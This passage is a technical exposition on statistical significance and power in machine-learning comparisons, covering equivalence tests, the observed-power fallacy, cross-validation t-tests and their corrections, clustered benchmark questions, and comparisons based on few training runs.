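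The result of a power calculation depends on its assumptions. The hardest to choose is the true difference, which the experiment is meant to measure. Card and colleagues suggest trying a range of values, guided by validation data or by earlier improvements on the same task. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they checked whether validation data are a good guide by comparing each submission with the best one before it. Based on the validation data, 19 improvements should have had at least 80% power. Of these, 14 (74%) were significant on the test set, about as many as expected.

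Kotawala checked the formula in a similar way, by repeatedly drawing the prescribed number of questions from real models' results. In three comparisons, the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but the gaps in those comparisons were known and fairly large, between 6 and 10 points. Neither check helps a researcher who has guessed the wrong δ.

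### Trading one error for the other

With a fixed sample size, a stricter alpha raises the threshold that a measured gain must exceed, so the test is less likely to detect a true gain. The table shows this effect for 16 runs per method, a standard deviation of 5 points and a true gain of 3 points. The test is one-sided because the researcher only wants to know whether the new method is better.

| Alpha | Measured gap needed | Real 3-point gains missed |
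|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 points | 74% |
| 5% | 2.9 points | 48% |
| 20% | 1.5 points | 20% |

The best row depends on what happens after the test. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for changing a small model that takes little compute to train. Ten of them would truly improve it by 3 points and the other 90 would have no effect, but the laboratory doesn't know which are which. It screens every idea with 16 runs per method, then retests the ideas that pass with 50 new runs per method and a one-sided alpha of 1%, which gives the second test a power of 75%.

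| Average result | Screening at 5% | Screening at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless ideas that pass the screen | 4.5 | 18 |
| Real gains that pass the screen | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Worthless ideas confirmed by the second test | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Real gains confirmed by the second test | 3.9 | 6.0 |

With the looser screen, about 16 more ideas reach the second test and about two more improvements are confirmed, so each additional confirmed improvement takes roughly eight extra retests, or 800 runs. That is worthwhile if a run takes a few minutes, but the laboratory might reasonably prefer the stricter screen if each retest occupied a large computing cluster for a week.

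Announcing results straight after the 20% screen would be much harder to defend. On average, 18 of the 26 announced improvements would be worthless, and much of the harm would fall on other researchers. After the second test, only about 3% of the confirmed improvements are worthless. The second test has to use fresh runs because many ideas pass the first because of lucky scores, and reusing those scores would count the luck twice.

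### Reading "not significant" as "no difference"

Comparing the minimum detectable effect with plausible gains shows how weakly a nonsignificant result supports the claim that two methods are equal. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change in meaning when a different language model uses them, makes this comparison for one of its null results. It observed a difference of 0.009 on its measure of drift, but the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.033. The quadratic rule implies that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as much data. The study concludes that its result fits a small effect at least as well as no effect.

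To support a claim of no important difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test with a chosen margin. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether it lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because the equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each with an alpha of 5%.

An equivalence test and an ordinary test can both reject their null hypotheses. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two models on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero, which suggests that one model is slightly better, but it also excludes differences as large as the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages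 for four models, all under 5 points and within its margin of 10. That margin is the tolerance *NOLLI* uses for its difficulty levels, but it would be far too generous for ranking models.

Claims of equivalence are especially common for compressed language models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that compression caused little or no loss. None stated a margin in advance, so readers had no standard for checking them.

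In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model answered the same 1,000 mathematics questions. Only the first version was right on 9.1% of the questions and only the second was right on 8.5%, so their scores differed by just 0.58 points. The more often two models disagree in this way, the more questions an equivalence test needs at a given margin. An equivalence test on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needs nearly three times as many questions as one on the harder GPQA, because compressed models and their originals typically disagree on 14% of MMLU questions and 4.8% of GPQA questions.

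If the two compressed versions are truly equal, establishing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take about 3,800 questions, not the 2,730 that Singh calculates. Both one-sided tests have to succeed, so each needs a power of 90%. With 2,730 questions, the overall power would be only about 60%.

Singh's number would be right for a non-inferiority test, which uses only one of the two margins. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) describes how this test is used in medicine to show that a treatment is not unacceptably harmful. The test also suits most claims about compression, since it is not a problem if the compressed model is better than the original.

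### Calculating power from the observed effect

After a nonsignificant result, researchers sometimes put the measured gap into the power formula as if it were the true gap. The calculated power is low, and they conclude that the experiment was too small to detect an effect that probably exists. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, called this approach "fundamentally flawed" and documented how often the literature recommended it.

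Observed power, which is calculated by assuming that the true gap equals the measured gap, depends only on the p-value and alpha. In a two-sided 5% test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 means the measured gap lies on the significance threshold. If the true gap were the same size, half of all repetitions would fall above the threshold, so the observed power is 50%. A p-value of 0.32 always corresponds to an observed power of about 17%, and a p-value of 1 corresponds to 5%. Every nonsignificant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, however large the experiment was. So low observed power cannot explain why a result was not significant, because it is only another way of reporting that it wasn't.

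Schmidt and colleagues use two results from medicine to show that observed power doesn't indicate how precise an estimate is. Both results are risk ratios, where 1 means no difference, and both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. The first estimate is 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91, which is too imprecise to show much. The second is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which rules out every difference larger than about 1%.

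The practice persists. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists it as a common error, and *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolkit that compares language-processing systems and can estimate power by resampling the observed scores. The toolkit also calculates power in advance from an effect that the user specifies, which is a sound way to plan a test set.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that critics apply a double standard, since researchers often plan experiments around a published effect, and that estimate is as uncertain as one from their own data. This is a fair criticism of careless planning, and the five-run pilot above shows how badly such planning can go. However, observed power still does not help interpret a result, because it adds nothing to the p-value. For both planning and interpretation, it is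 better to set δ to the smallest gain that would matter, which does not depend on a noisy estimate.

Kotawala's own diagnostic comes close to the fallacy. It divides the number of questions in the benchmark by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison this ratio is only another form of the p-value, and offers it as a guide to how large a benchmark should be. In one example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

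Once the data are in, a confidence interval shows which differences are compatible with them, which observed power does not. Suppose a new model leads by 1 point in the 500-question example, with a 95% interval from −4 to +6 points. If a 3-point gain would be worth having, the experiment has neither found one nor ruled one out. An interval from −0.5 to +2.5 points would also include zero, but it would be good evidence against a 3-point gain.

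## Repeated measurements that are not independent

Suppose a researcher tests two models on 500 questions and then, by mistake, enters every result four times. The measured gap stays the same, but the calculated standard error halves because the formula now uses 2,000 questions. With alpha set to 5%, about a third of comparisons between equal models would end in a false claim of superiority.

When data are scarce, many researchers train and test two methods many times on different parts of one dataset and treat every repetition as a new measurement. The repetitions share examples, so if the dataset happens to suit one method, that method will tend to win in most of them. An ordinary t-test then makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because its standard error is correct only for independent measurements.

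### Five tests on one small dataset

Dietterich studied this problem by comparing five tests for deciding which of two learning algorithms produces more accurate classifiers. He considered datasets of 300 examples, which are too small to set aside a large test set.

Two of the tests need only one split of the data. The researcher trains both algorithms on two thirds of the examples and tests them on the remaining third. McNemar's test counts the examples that exactly one classifier gets right. The test for a difference of proportions compares the two accuracies using the standard-error formula for separate test sets.

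The difference-of-proportions test ignores the pairing of results on the same examples. Suppose two classifiers get 65 and 55 of the same 100 examples right. This test gives a p-value of 0.15 regardless of which examples each gets right. McNemar's test gives 0.002 if the better classifier alone is right on 10 examples and the other alone on none, but about 0.28 if those counts are 40 and 30.

The other three tests train each algorithm several times:

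- For the resampled t-test, the researcher makes many random splits, usually 30, and applies a paired t-test to the 30 differences in accuracy. Both the training sets and the test sets overlap. Dietterich called this the most popular test in machine learning at the time.
- For the 10-fold cross-validated t-test, the researcher divides the data into ten equal parts, or folds. Each fold is the test set once, while the other nine form the training set. The test sets no longer overlap, but any two training sets have eight of their nine folds in common.
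- For the 5×2 cross-validation test, which Dietterich devised, the researcher divides the data at random into halves, trains on each half and tests on the other, and repeats this with five random divisions.

### What Dietterich measured

To count type-I errors, Dietterich needed algorithms that were equally accurate on average. He first simulated two algorithms by fixing their probabilities of error on each example. For an overall error rate of 10%, algorithm A had a 5% chance of error on one half of the population and 15% on the other half. Algorithm B had the same chances with the halves swapped. A random sample of 300 examples rarely contains equal numbers from the two halves, so one algorithm usually has an advantage in that sample. Dietterich drew 1,000 samples and ran every test at the 5% level.

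The resampled t-test had by far the highest rate of false claims. An imbalance in the 300 examples carries over from split to split, so additional splits only make an accidental lead look more certain. The false-positive rate, calculated from the simulation's design, is about 11% with 30 splits and 24% with 100.

The difference-of-proportions test's type-I error rate also exceeded 5%, but for another reason. The simulated algorithms tended to make errors on different examples, so a test set that lowered one's score raised the other's, and the gap between them varied more than the formula assumes. At a classification error rate of 40%, the highest that Dietterich tried, the same kind of calculation gives a type-I error rate of about 7%. Real classifiers mostly make errors on the same examples, so the formula overstates the standard error and the test misses real differences.

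Dietterich then compared two real algorithms. C4.5 builds decision trees, and nearest neighbour gives a new example the class of the most similar training example. Their accuracies differed on all three of his datasets, so he weakened the more accurate algorithm until they matched. On two datasets he distorted nearest neighbour's measure of similarity, and on the third he added random errors to C4.5's answers. To measure power, he weakened the algorithm by different amounts to create true differences of known size.

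| Test | Type-I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's | Never above the 5% target | Slightly below 5×2 cross-validation |
| Difference of proportions | Above target in the simulation, acceptable with real algorithms | Low |
| Resampled t-test | Far above target in the simulation | Not measured, because Dietterich had already rejected the test |
| 10-fold cross-validated t-test | Up to twice the target with real algorithms | Highest |
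| 5×2 cross-validation | Acceptable, except in some artificial cases | Highest of the tests with acceptable type-I error |

The simulation did not expose the fault in 10-fold cross-validation because it trained no models and so had no overlapping training sets. Part of this test's high power comes from rejecting too easily, which finds more real differences but also more false ones. A fair comparison of power would first bring its type-I error down to 5%. Dietterich nevertheless recommended the test to researchers who consider a missed improvement the worse error.

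None of the acceptable tests detected improvements reliably. On a letter-recognition task, they detected a true 10-point difference only about a third of the time, mostly because the test set was small. If two classifiers disagree on 45 of 100 test examples, the formula for McNemar's test gives a standard error of 6.7 points, so a 10-point lead is only 1.5 standard errors.

Dietterich recommended 5×2 cross-validation for algorithms that are practical to run ten times and McNemar's test for those that can be run only once. He called these conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three datasets. The good results for McNemar's test also depend on the small test sets, where data noise is much larger than the training noise that the test ignores. If training noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per method and the classifiers disagree on 16% of examples, the false-positive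 rate for a claim about the *algorithms* is about 6% with 100 test examples but nearly 60% with 10,000.

### The 5×2 test and its F variant

Results on two test sets can be related even when the sets do not overlap. Dietterich gives the example of a class that contains a small, isolated cluster of examples. If the whole cluster lands in one half of the data, nearest neighbour does badly on both halves. It misclassifies the cluster after training on the other half, and after training on the cluster it can misclassify other examples nearby. If the cluster is divided evenly, nearest neighbour does well on both halves. In 10-fold cross-validation on the letter-recognition task, Dietterich found a correlation between folds that was significantly different from zero, but he found none between folds from independent datasets.

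In early experiments, Dietterich traced the excessive t values mainly to the numerator, the average difference over the folds, which was sometimes far from the truth. He therefore replaced the average with a single difference:

t = d₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5).

Here d₁ is the difference in accuracy on the first fold of the first division, and each s² is the variance of the two differences from one division, which is (a − b)²/2 for differences a and b. The result is significant at the 5% level if |t| exceeds 2.57, the threshold for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The derivation assumes several kinds of independence that Dietterich knew to be false. He chose five divisions because both fewer and more increased the type-I error.

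Because the numerator uses a single difference, the result depends on the arbitrary order of the divisions. Suppose the five divisions give these pairs of differences, in points: (4, 2), (5, 1), (3, 3), (6, 2) and (4, 0). The denominator is 2.28. If the 4 from the first division comes first, t is 1.75 and the result is not significant. If the 6 comes first, t is 2.63 and the result is significant, even though the ten differences are the same.

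Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed this kind of dependence and proposed a statistic that uses all ten differences:

F = (sum of the ten squared differences) / (2 × sum of the five variances).

The 5% threshold is 4.74, from an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 120/52 = 2.3 whatever the order, so the difference is not significant. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had a lower type-I error and higher power than the original. However, each algorithm still trains on only half of the available data, and the algorithm that is better with 150 examples may not be better with 300.

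### Correcting the standard error

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the many random splits and corrected the variance instead. Suppose there are J splits, each measured difference has variance σ², and any two differences have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

More splits shrink only the second term. The part of the error that all splits share, σ²ρ, remains however large J becomes.

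The usual estimate also misses this shared part for another reason. The researcher estimates σ² from S², the spread of the J differences around their own average. An error that raises all the differences equally doesn't change their spread, so S² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the true variance of the average by this quantity gives the factor by which the researcher should multiply S²:

1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

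An ordinary t-test uses 1/J. To use the longer factor, the researcher needs ρ, which is hard to estimate from one dataset. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that the outcome on a test example depends on the example and on the *size* of the training set, but not on which examples are in the training set. The correlation then comes only from test examples that two splits share. If each split has n₁ training and n₂ test examples, an average over n₂ examples has a variance of v/n₂, where v is the variance for one example. Two random test sets drawn from the same n₁ + n₂ examples have n₂²/(n₁ + n₂) examples in common on average, which gives their averages a covariance of v/(n₁ + n₂). The correlation is the ratio of the two:

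ρ = n₂/(n₁ + n₂), and therefore ρ/(1 − ρ) = n₂/n₁.

The corrected resampled t-test replaces 1/J with 1/J + n₂/n₁ and changes nothing else. For ten splits with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the factor rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 1/9 = 0.211. This makes the variance 2.11 times as large and the standard error √2.11 ≈ 1.45 times as large. The table shows how often the uncorrected 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis if the assumed correlation is right and the differences follow a normal distribution.

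| 90/10 splits | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error | False-positive rate without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 S | 0.46 S | 15% |
| 30 | 0.18 S | 0.38 S | 33% |
| 100 | 0.10 S | 0.35 S | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 S | 0.33 S | 85% |

Without the correction, a researcher could make almost any two equally good algorithms appear significantly different by running enough splits. The corrected standard error never falls below a third of S, however many splits are run, because new splits of the same data cannot replace new data.

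Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 samples of 300 examples from the letter-recognition data, again with a decision tree and a distorted nearest-neighbour classifier, and with alpha set to 10%. They called the uncorrected resampled test's false-positive rate "ridiculously high". The corrected test's rate stayed at or barely above 10%. The corrected test was also more powerful than 5×2 cross-validation, even when they discarded 40% of the corrected test's data so that both tests compared algorithms trained on 150 examples. The 5×2 test loses power because its numerator is a single difference, while the corrected test's numerator averaged 15 differences. Using more than 15 splits brought little further gain.

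They also found that a single-split t-test closely related to McNemar's test produced too many false positives. This qualifies Dietterich's favourable verdict on McNemar's test, and is expected of a test that uses only one trained classifier from each algorithm.

The weak point of the correction is its approximation of ρ as n₂/(n₁ + n₂). The choice of training examples affects the results, especially for unstable methods such as decision trees, so the true correlation can be higher or lower. Nadeau and Bengio offer a more cautious alternative that estimates the variance directly. The researcher splits the data into two halves, runs the whole comparison on each and measures how far the results differ. Half-sized datasets give noisier results, so this method tends to overestimate the variance and make the test too strict. It also takes 5 to 10 times as much computation.

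*The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments* (Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) avoids the correction by making the measurements independent. If the data come from a simulator or a practically unlimited source, the researcher can draw a new training set for every run and use ordinary tests. With only one finite dataset, the researcher can treat it as the population and draw training sets from it at random. These draws are independent given that dataset, so the tests support conclusions only about it. If the dataset happens to favour one algorithm, enough draws will make that advantage statistically significant.

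### How folds and repetitions change the verdict

Researchers using cross-validation must choose the number of folds, K, and how many times, M, to repeat the procedure with new random folds. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, measured how much these choices affect the outcome of a comparison. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and made two copies. They added a random vector to the coefficients of one copy and subtracted the same vector from the other, so neither had a built-in advantage. They then compared the copies on brain scans from three studies, where the task was to recognise Alzheimer's disease, autism or a child's sex.

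With an uncorrected paired t-test, more repetitions produced more significant differences. On the scans of children, increasing the repetitions from one to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average, while increasing the folds from 2 to 50 raised it by only 7 points.

The correction factor helps to explain why repetitions matter so much more than folds. It was derived for random splits, but researchers also apply it to cross-validation, where K folds repeated M times give K × M differences and n₂/n₁ is 1/(K − 1). The true variance is then about 1 + M × K/(K − 1) times what the uncorrected test assumes. With 50 folds, this ratio rises from about 2 for one repetition to about 11 for ten. With one repetition, it falls from 3 for 2 folds to about 2 for 50.

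Jafrasteh and colleagues found that the corrected t-test was more cautious but still depended on K and M. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because one round of 2-fold cross-validation yields only two differences. A t-test on two differences is significant only if their mean is more than 12.7 standard errors from zero, which rarely happens. Some significant results in this experiment may not be type-I errors, because each comparison used one random vector throughout, and adding a particular vector may really make a classifier slightly more accurate than subtracting it. But ten repetitions use the same people as one, so better detection of such small differences can hardly explain a rise of 49 points.

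The choices also matter for commonly used classifiers. Jafrasteh and colleagues compared five in pairs, using 25 combinations of K and M and four tests. Averaged over pairs and datasets, the share of significant results ranged from 30% for DeLong's test, which compares how well two classifiers rank the cases, to 44% for McNemar's. On the scans of children, every pair's difference was non-significant under at least one of the 100 combinations of set-up and test. Jafrasteh and colleagues warn that a researcher could search these combinations for a significant result, so the set-up should be fixed before the comparison.

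### Questions that come in groups

Evaluations of language models seldom use cross-validation, but their questions are often related. A reading test may include five questions about each passage, and a multilingual benchmark may contain the same problem in ten languages. A model that misinterprets a passage can get all five questions wrong.

If each group has m questions and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

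1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent questions. Suppose that the 500 questions in the running example belong to 100 passages with five questions each, and that ρ is 0.3. The variance is 2.2 times as large, so the 500 questions give only as much information as 227 independent ones. A test that ignores the groups has an actual false-positive rate of about 19% instead of 5%. In the paired comparison of two models with 80% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.7 points, and the gap needed for significance from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

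In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the *differences* in the models' scores. A passage that is equally hard for both models contributes nothing to ρ. The differences are correlated when some passages suit one model and some suit the other.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. The researcher subtracts the average difference between the models from the difference on each question. The researcher then adds up these deviations within each group, squares the group totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. Deviations with the same sign make a group's total larger, so the standard error rises to reflect the correlation in the data, and the researcher does not have to guess ρ. The method needs a fair number of groups, since the group totals are the independent measurements.

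Whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on the unit of analysis. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* uses a benchmark of 400 cases that belong to ten scenarios. In one comparison of the same agent under two conditions, McNemar's test on the individual cases gave a p-value of 0.0002, while a test on the ten scenario totals gave 0.41. The evidence for a difference therefore depended on treating cases from the same scenario as independent. The difference may still be real, because a test on ten units has little power.

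### One seed for all questions

Even unrelated questions can give related results if the evaluation software uses one random choice for all of them. In the benchmark just described, each case offers the agent a list of tools, and the order of the list can change the outcome. The software uses one seed for the whole run when ordering the lists, so a new seed can reorder the tools in many cases at once.

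The study tested whether this matters by self-comparison. If the cases vary independently, the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs should be

√(I/(2n)),

where n is the number of cases and I the share of cases on which two runs disagree. For one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, the formula predicts 1.33 points. Its scores under five seeds had a standard deviation of 2.09 points. Averaged over seven agents, the variance was 1.7 times the prediction. There were only three to six seeds per agent, so the figure is imprecise, but chance is an unlikely explanation: in a simulation with independent cases, a ratio that high occurred in only 1.6% of 20,000 repetitions.

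When the researchers gave every case its own random order, the excess disappeared. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation fell to 1.21 points, compared with a predicted 1.31. The variance ratio for the three agents they tested this way was 0.9.

If the variance is 1.7 times what a test assumes, a 5% test gives a false positive in about 13% of comparisons between equal methods. At that rate, about 7 of the study's 52 self-comparisons would have been significant, but only 3 were. The variance ratio is still better evidence than this count, because the count was inconclusive and the exact version of McNemar's test has a false-positive rate below its nominal 5% when few cases change.

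A test can also treat each run as one measurement. It then needs no assumptions about the cases, which may be related in any way, as long as each run's random choices are independent of those in the other runs. The study did this with a randomisation test on six runs per method. The researcher calculates the difference between the two methods' average scores, then recalculates it for all 924 ways of dividing the 12 runs into two groups of six. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

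To compare power, the researchers introduced effects of known size. They took 12 runs of Llama-3.1-8B with separate random orders for each case and split them at random into two groups of six. They then picked a random set of cases and changed successes on those cases to failures in every run of one group. They repeated this 2,000 times.

| Planted effect | Randomisation test, six runs per group | McNemar's test, one run per group |
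|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Found in 74.5% | Found in 12.8% |
| 3 points | Found in 100% | Found in 29.5% |

The randomisation test had an advantage in this comparison because it used six times as many runs, and all 2,000 repetitions reshuffled the same 12 runs. The percentages therefore only illustrate the gain. The test also cannot work with very few runs. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the methods, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, however large the difference.

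## Comparisons based on a few training runs

An exact two-sided randomisation test, also called a permutation test, cannot give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per method, so at the usual 5% level it never produces a false claim of superiority and never detects an improvement. The test needs at least four runs per method, which lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.03.

Many comparisons of training methods are about this small, because every extra run costs as much as the first. Colas and colleagues noted in 2018 that every paper in an earlier review of deep reinforcement learning had used five seeds or fewer. (In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards.)

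A t-test can reach significance with only two runs per method because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Two or three runs are too few to check this assumption, and even when it holds, the test rarely detects a real difference. The powers below come from simulations in the 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues, with normally distributed scores and gains measured in units of the standard deviation between runs.

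| Runs per method | Smallest p-value in a permutation test | t-test power, gain of 1 standard deviation | t-test power, gain of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 56% | 99% |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the last column corresponds to a gain of 10 points. A comparison with three runs per method would miss that gain more than half the time.

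With three runs per method, a one-sided permutation test can give a p-value no lower than 0.05, and it reaches 0.05 only when every run of the new method beats every run of the old one. If scores are normally distributed, this happens in about a quarter of comparisons when the true gain is one standard deviation and in about 62% when it is two. A single run per method gives no estimate of training noise, so any test must take that estimate from another source.

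### One program against itself

The self-comparison by Colas and colleagues shows that a false difference can look convincing with five runs. They used a standard implementation of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run. They scored each training run by its average reward over the last 100 evaluation episodes. The 95% intervals around the two learning curves barely overlapped, and Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances, gave a p-value of 0.031.

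One false positive does not mean that a test is faulty, so Colas and colleagues measured the false-positive rate. They took 42 runs of one DDPG program, drew two separate sets from them at random, tested the sets against each other and repeated this many times. With five runs in each set, Welch's test found a significant difference slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time, possibly because the 42 scores seemed to cluster around two values. A test based on a bootstrap interval, which the next part explains, found one about 10% of the time.

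Colas and colleagues' second example, about missed improvements, compares two variants of DDPG. One explores by adding noise to the robot's actions and the other by adding noise to the network's parameters. With five runs each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, and the p-value was 0.10. They calculated that if the true difference were equal to the measured one, five runs per variant would miss it 51% of the time and ten runs 19%. When they used ten runs each, the difference was significant.

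Those percentages apply to a one-sided test. The two-sided test would miss the difference about 63% of the time with five runs and 30% with ten. The 51% also does not help interpret the first experiment, because it is one minus the observed power. The calculation was more useful for planning the second experiment, though it relied on a difference and two standard deviations estimated from five runs.

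### Tests that make too many false claims

In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues compared six statistical tests on simulated scores with normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. They also trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on Half-Cheetah and drew small samples from the resulting scores. To measure false positives, they shifted the two distributions so that their centres coincided.

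The bootstrap test had the highest false-positive rate with few runs. It draws new samples from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, records the difference in means each time, and claims a difference if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero. We can work out roughly how often it errs when scores are normal:

1. The means of the new samples vary less than they should, because the bootstrap in effect divides by *n* where an unbiased estimate of the variance divides by *n* − 1. With five runs, the standard error is too small by a factor of √(4/5), or about 0.89.
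2. The interval extends about 1.96 of these standard errors to each side, which is 1.75 of the correctly estimated ones.
3. With five runs per method, a t-test would require 2.31. A threshold of 1.75 gives a false-positive rate of about 12%.

The same calculation gives 8% with ten runs, 6% with 20 and 5.5% with 50. These results are consistent with the roughly 10% found from the 42 DDPG runs, and with the guide's advice never to use the test with fewer than 50 runs.

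The guide also advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but that advice seems to reflect how its authors programmed their test. The test found differences with two and three runs per method, which an exact two-sided test cannot do. With two runs, it found differences as often as a rule that claims a difference whenever all runs of one method beat all runs of the other. When the methods are equal, that rule claims a difference in a third of comparisons with two runs each and a tenth with three. An exact test with five runs per method has a false-positive rate of at most 4.8%, provided that equal methods produce the same distribution of scores. In the simulations with normally distributed scores, the permutation test with five runs had about the same power as the t-test.

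People often recommend the Mann–Whitney test, which replaces scores with their ranks, when scores are not normal. When Colas and colleagues used it to compare a skewed distribution with a symmetric one that had the same median, they got significant results far too often, and more runs made this worse. The test's null hypothesis is that a run of one method beats a run of the other half the time. Two distributions with the same median but different shapes can violate this hypothesis, and a larger sample detects the violation more reliably. A significant result is then a type-I error if the researcher claims that method A has a higher median than method B, but the claim that A usually beats B may be true.

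Welch's t-test performed best overall. Because skewed scores can still double its false-positive rate, the guide suggests an alpha of 1% when in doubt. With five runs per method and a gain of two standard deviations, that stricter alpha reduces an ordinary t-test's power from 79% to about 47%. Welch's test also has less power than the ordinary t-test in very small samples, with 37% compared with 47% for three runs per method and the same gain.

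### How many runs are enough

The sample-size formula, corrected for the t-test's higher threshold, gives the number of runs needed for 80% power. The simulations by Colas and colleagues match its results, but one recommendation in their text does not.

| True gain, in standard deviations | Runs per method by the formula | Simulated power of the t-test | Runs the guide says are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
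| 0.5 | 64 | 69% with 50 runs, 94% with 100 | More than 50 |
| 1 | 17 | 56% with 10 runs, 87% with 20 | Close to 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 79% with 5 runs, 99% with 10 | A bit more than 10 |

For the largest gain, "a bit more than 10" is about twice the necessary sample size. They probably gave this figure because five fell just short of 80% and the next sample size they simulated was ten. Their closing guidelines give "5, 10" for the same gain.

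Over 192 runs each of SAC and TD3, SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 standard deviations, a large gain by the standards of most benchmarks. The guide reports that tests of means need 10 to 15 runs per method to detect this difference with 80% power, and that tests of medians need 15 to 20. These two ranges are probably swapped. In the table behind them, the Mann–Whitney column shows differences detected with two runs per method, which is impossible for that test, while the t-test column shows none. If the column labels are swapped, tests of means need 15 to 20 runs, which is close to the 20 given by the formula.

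The guide adds that with five runs per method, the difference would have to be three to four times larger, but according to its simulations, a difference a little more than twice as large would be enough.

### New runs against one old score

Researchers often train their own method several times but copy the competitor's score from a paper or evaluate a single released model. They may then test whether the average of their runs differs from the competitor's score, treating that score as a fixed number. Suppose the researchers train their method three times, the two methods are equally good, and the scores of both vary between runs with standard deviation σ.

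1. The average of three new runs has a variance of σ²/3. The test uses this variance, which it estimates from the spread of the new runs.
2. The old score also came from a run with luck of its own, which adds σ². The gap therefore has a variance of σ²/3 + σ² = 4σ²/3.
3. This is four times what the test assumes, so the true standard error is twice as large.
4. With three runs, a two-sided 5% test requires a gap of 4.30 estimated standard errors. Measured in correct standard errors, this is only 2.15.
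5. Chance produces a gap that large in about 16% of comparisons.

More runs of the new method make the problem worse, because they reduce the standard error that the test uses but not the chance error in the old run's result.

| New runs against one old run | Standard error in the test | True standard error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 σ | 1.22 σ | 9% |
| 3 | 0.58 σ | 1.15 σ | 16% |
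| 5 | 0.45 σ | 1.10 σ | 32% |
| 10 | 0.32 σ | 1.05 σ | 51% |

Repeated splits of one dataset cause false claims for the same reason. If nobody can rerun the old method and only one old result exists, the researcher can multiply the estimated standard deviation by √(1 + 1/n) instead of √(1/n), where n is the number of new runs. This restores the 5% false-positive rate if the old method varies as much as the new one, which a single old run cannot confirm. If the old method can be rerun, dividing the runs equally is better. With six runs in total, three for each method give a standard error of 0.82 σ for the difference in means, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. Five for the new method and one for the old give 1.10 σ.

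*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recognise harmful requests to language models and harmful responses from them. It compares models of three sizes, each trained with three seeds, with an existing safeguard, GuardReasoner, at the same sizes. The gains were between 0.96 and 1.76 points, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.006. The paper states that it treats GuardReasoner's scores as fixed.

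If GuardReasoner's scores varied as much between training runs as the new scores did, every t statistic would be half as large and the p-values would lie between 0.016 and 0.024. Liu and colleagues' correction for three tests would raise all three p-values to 0.048, so the gains would only just remain significant.

The fixed comparison is correct, however, for testing whether extra training improves one particular model. Liu and colleagues can test this with three runs because they started each of their models from the corresponding GuardReasoner model. To show that the extra training generally improves models trained by the GuardReasoner method, they would have to train GuardReasoner several times and start a new run from each resulting model.

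### When more seeds stop helping

The runs of one method can also be correlated with each other. Researchers commonly tune a method's settings once, choose one split of the data and then vary only the network's initial weights. If the settings happen to suit the method unusually well, every run scores higher. Bouthillier and colleagues show that the variance of the average of such runs follows the formula that Nadeau and Bengio used for overlapping data splits, where ρ is now the correlation between runs. If ρ is 0.5, the average of five runs is only as precise as the average of 1.7 independent ones, and however many runs are averaged, the result is never more precise than the average of two independent runs.

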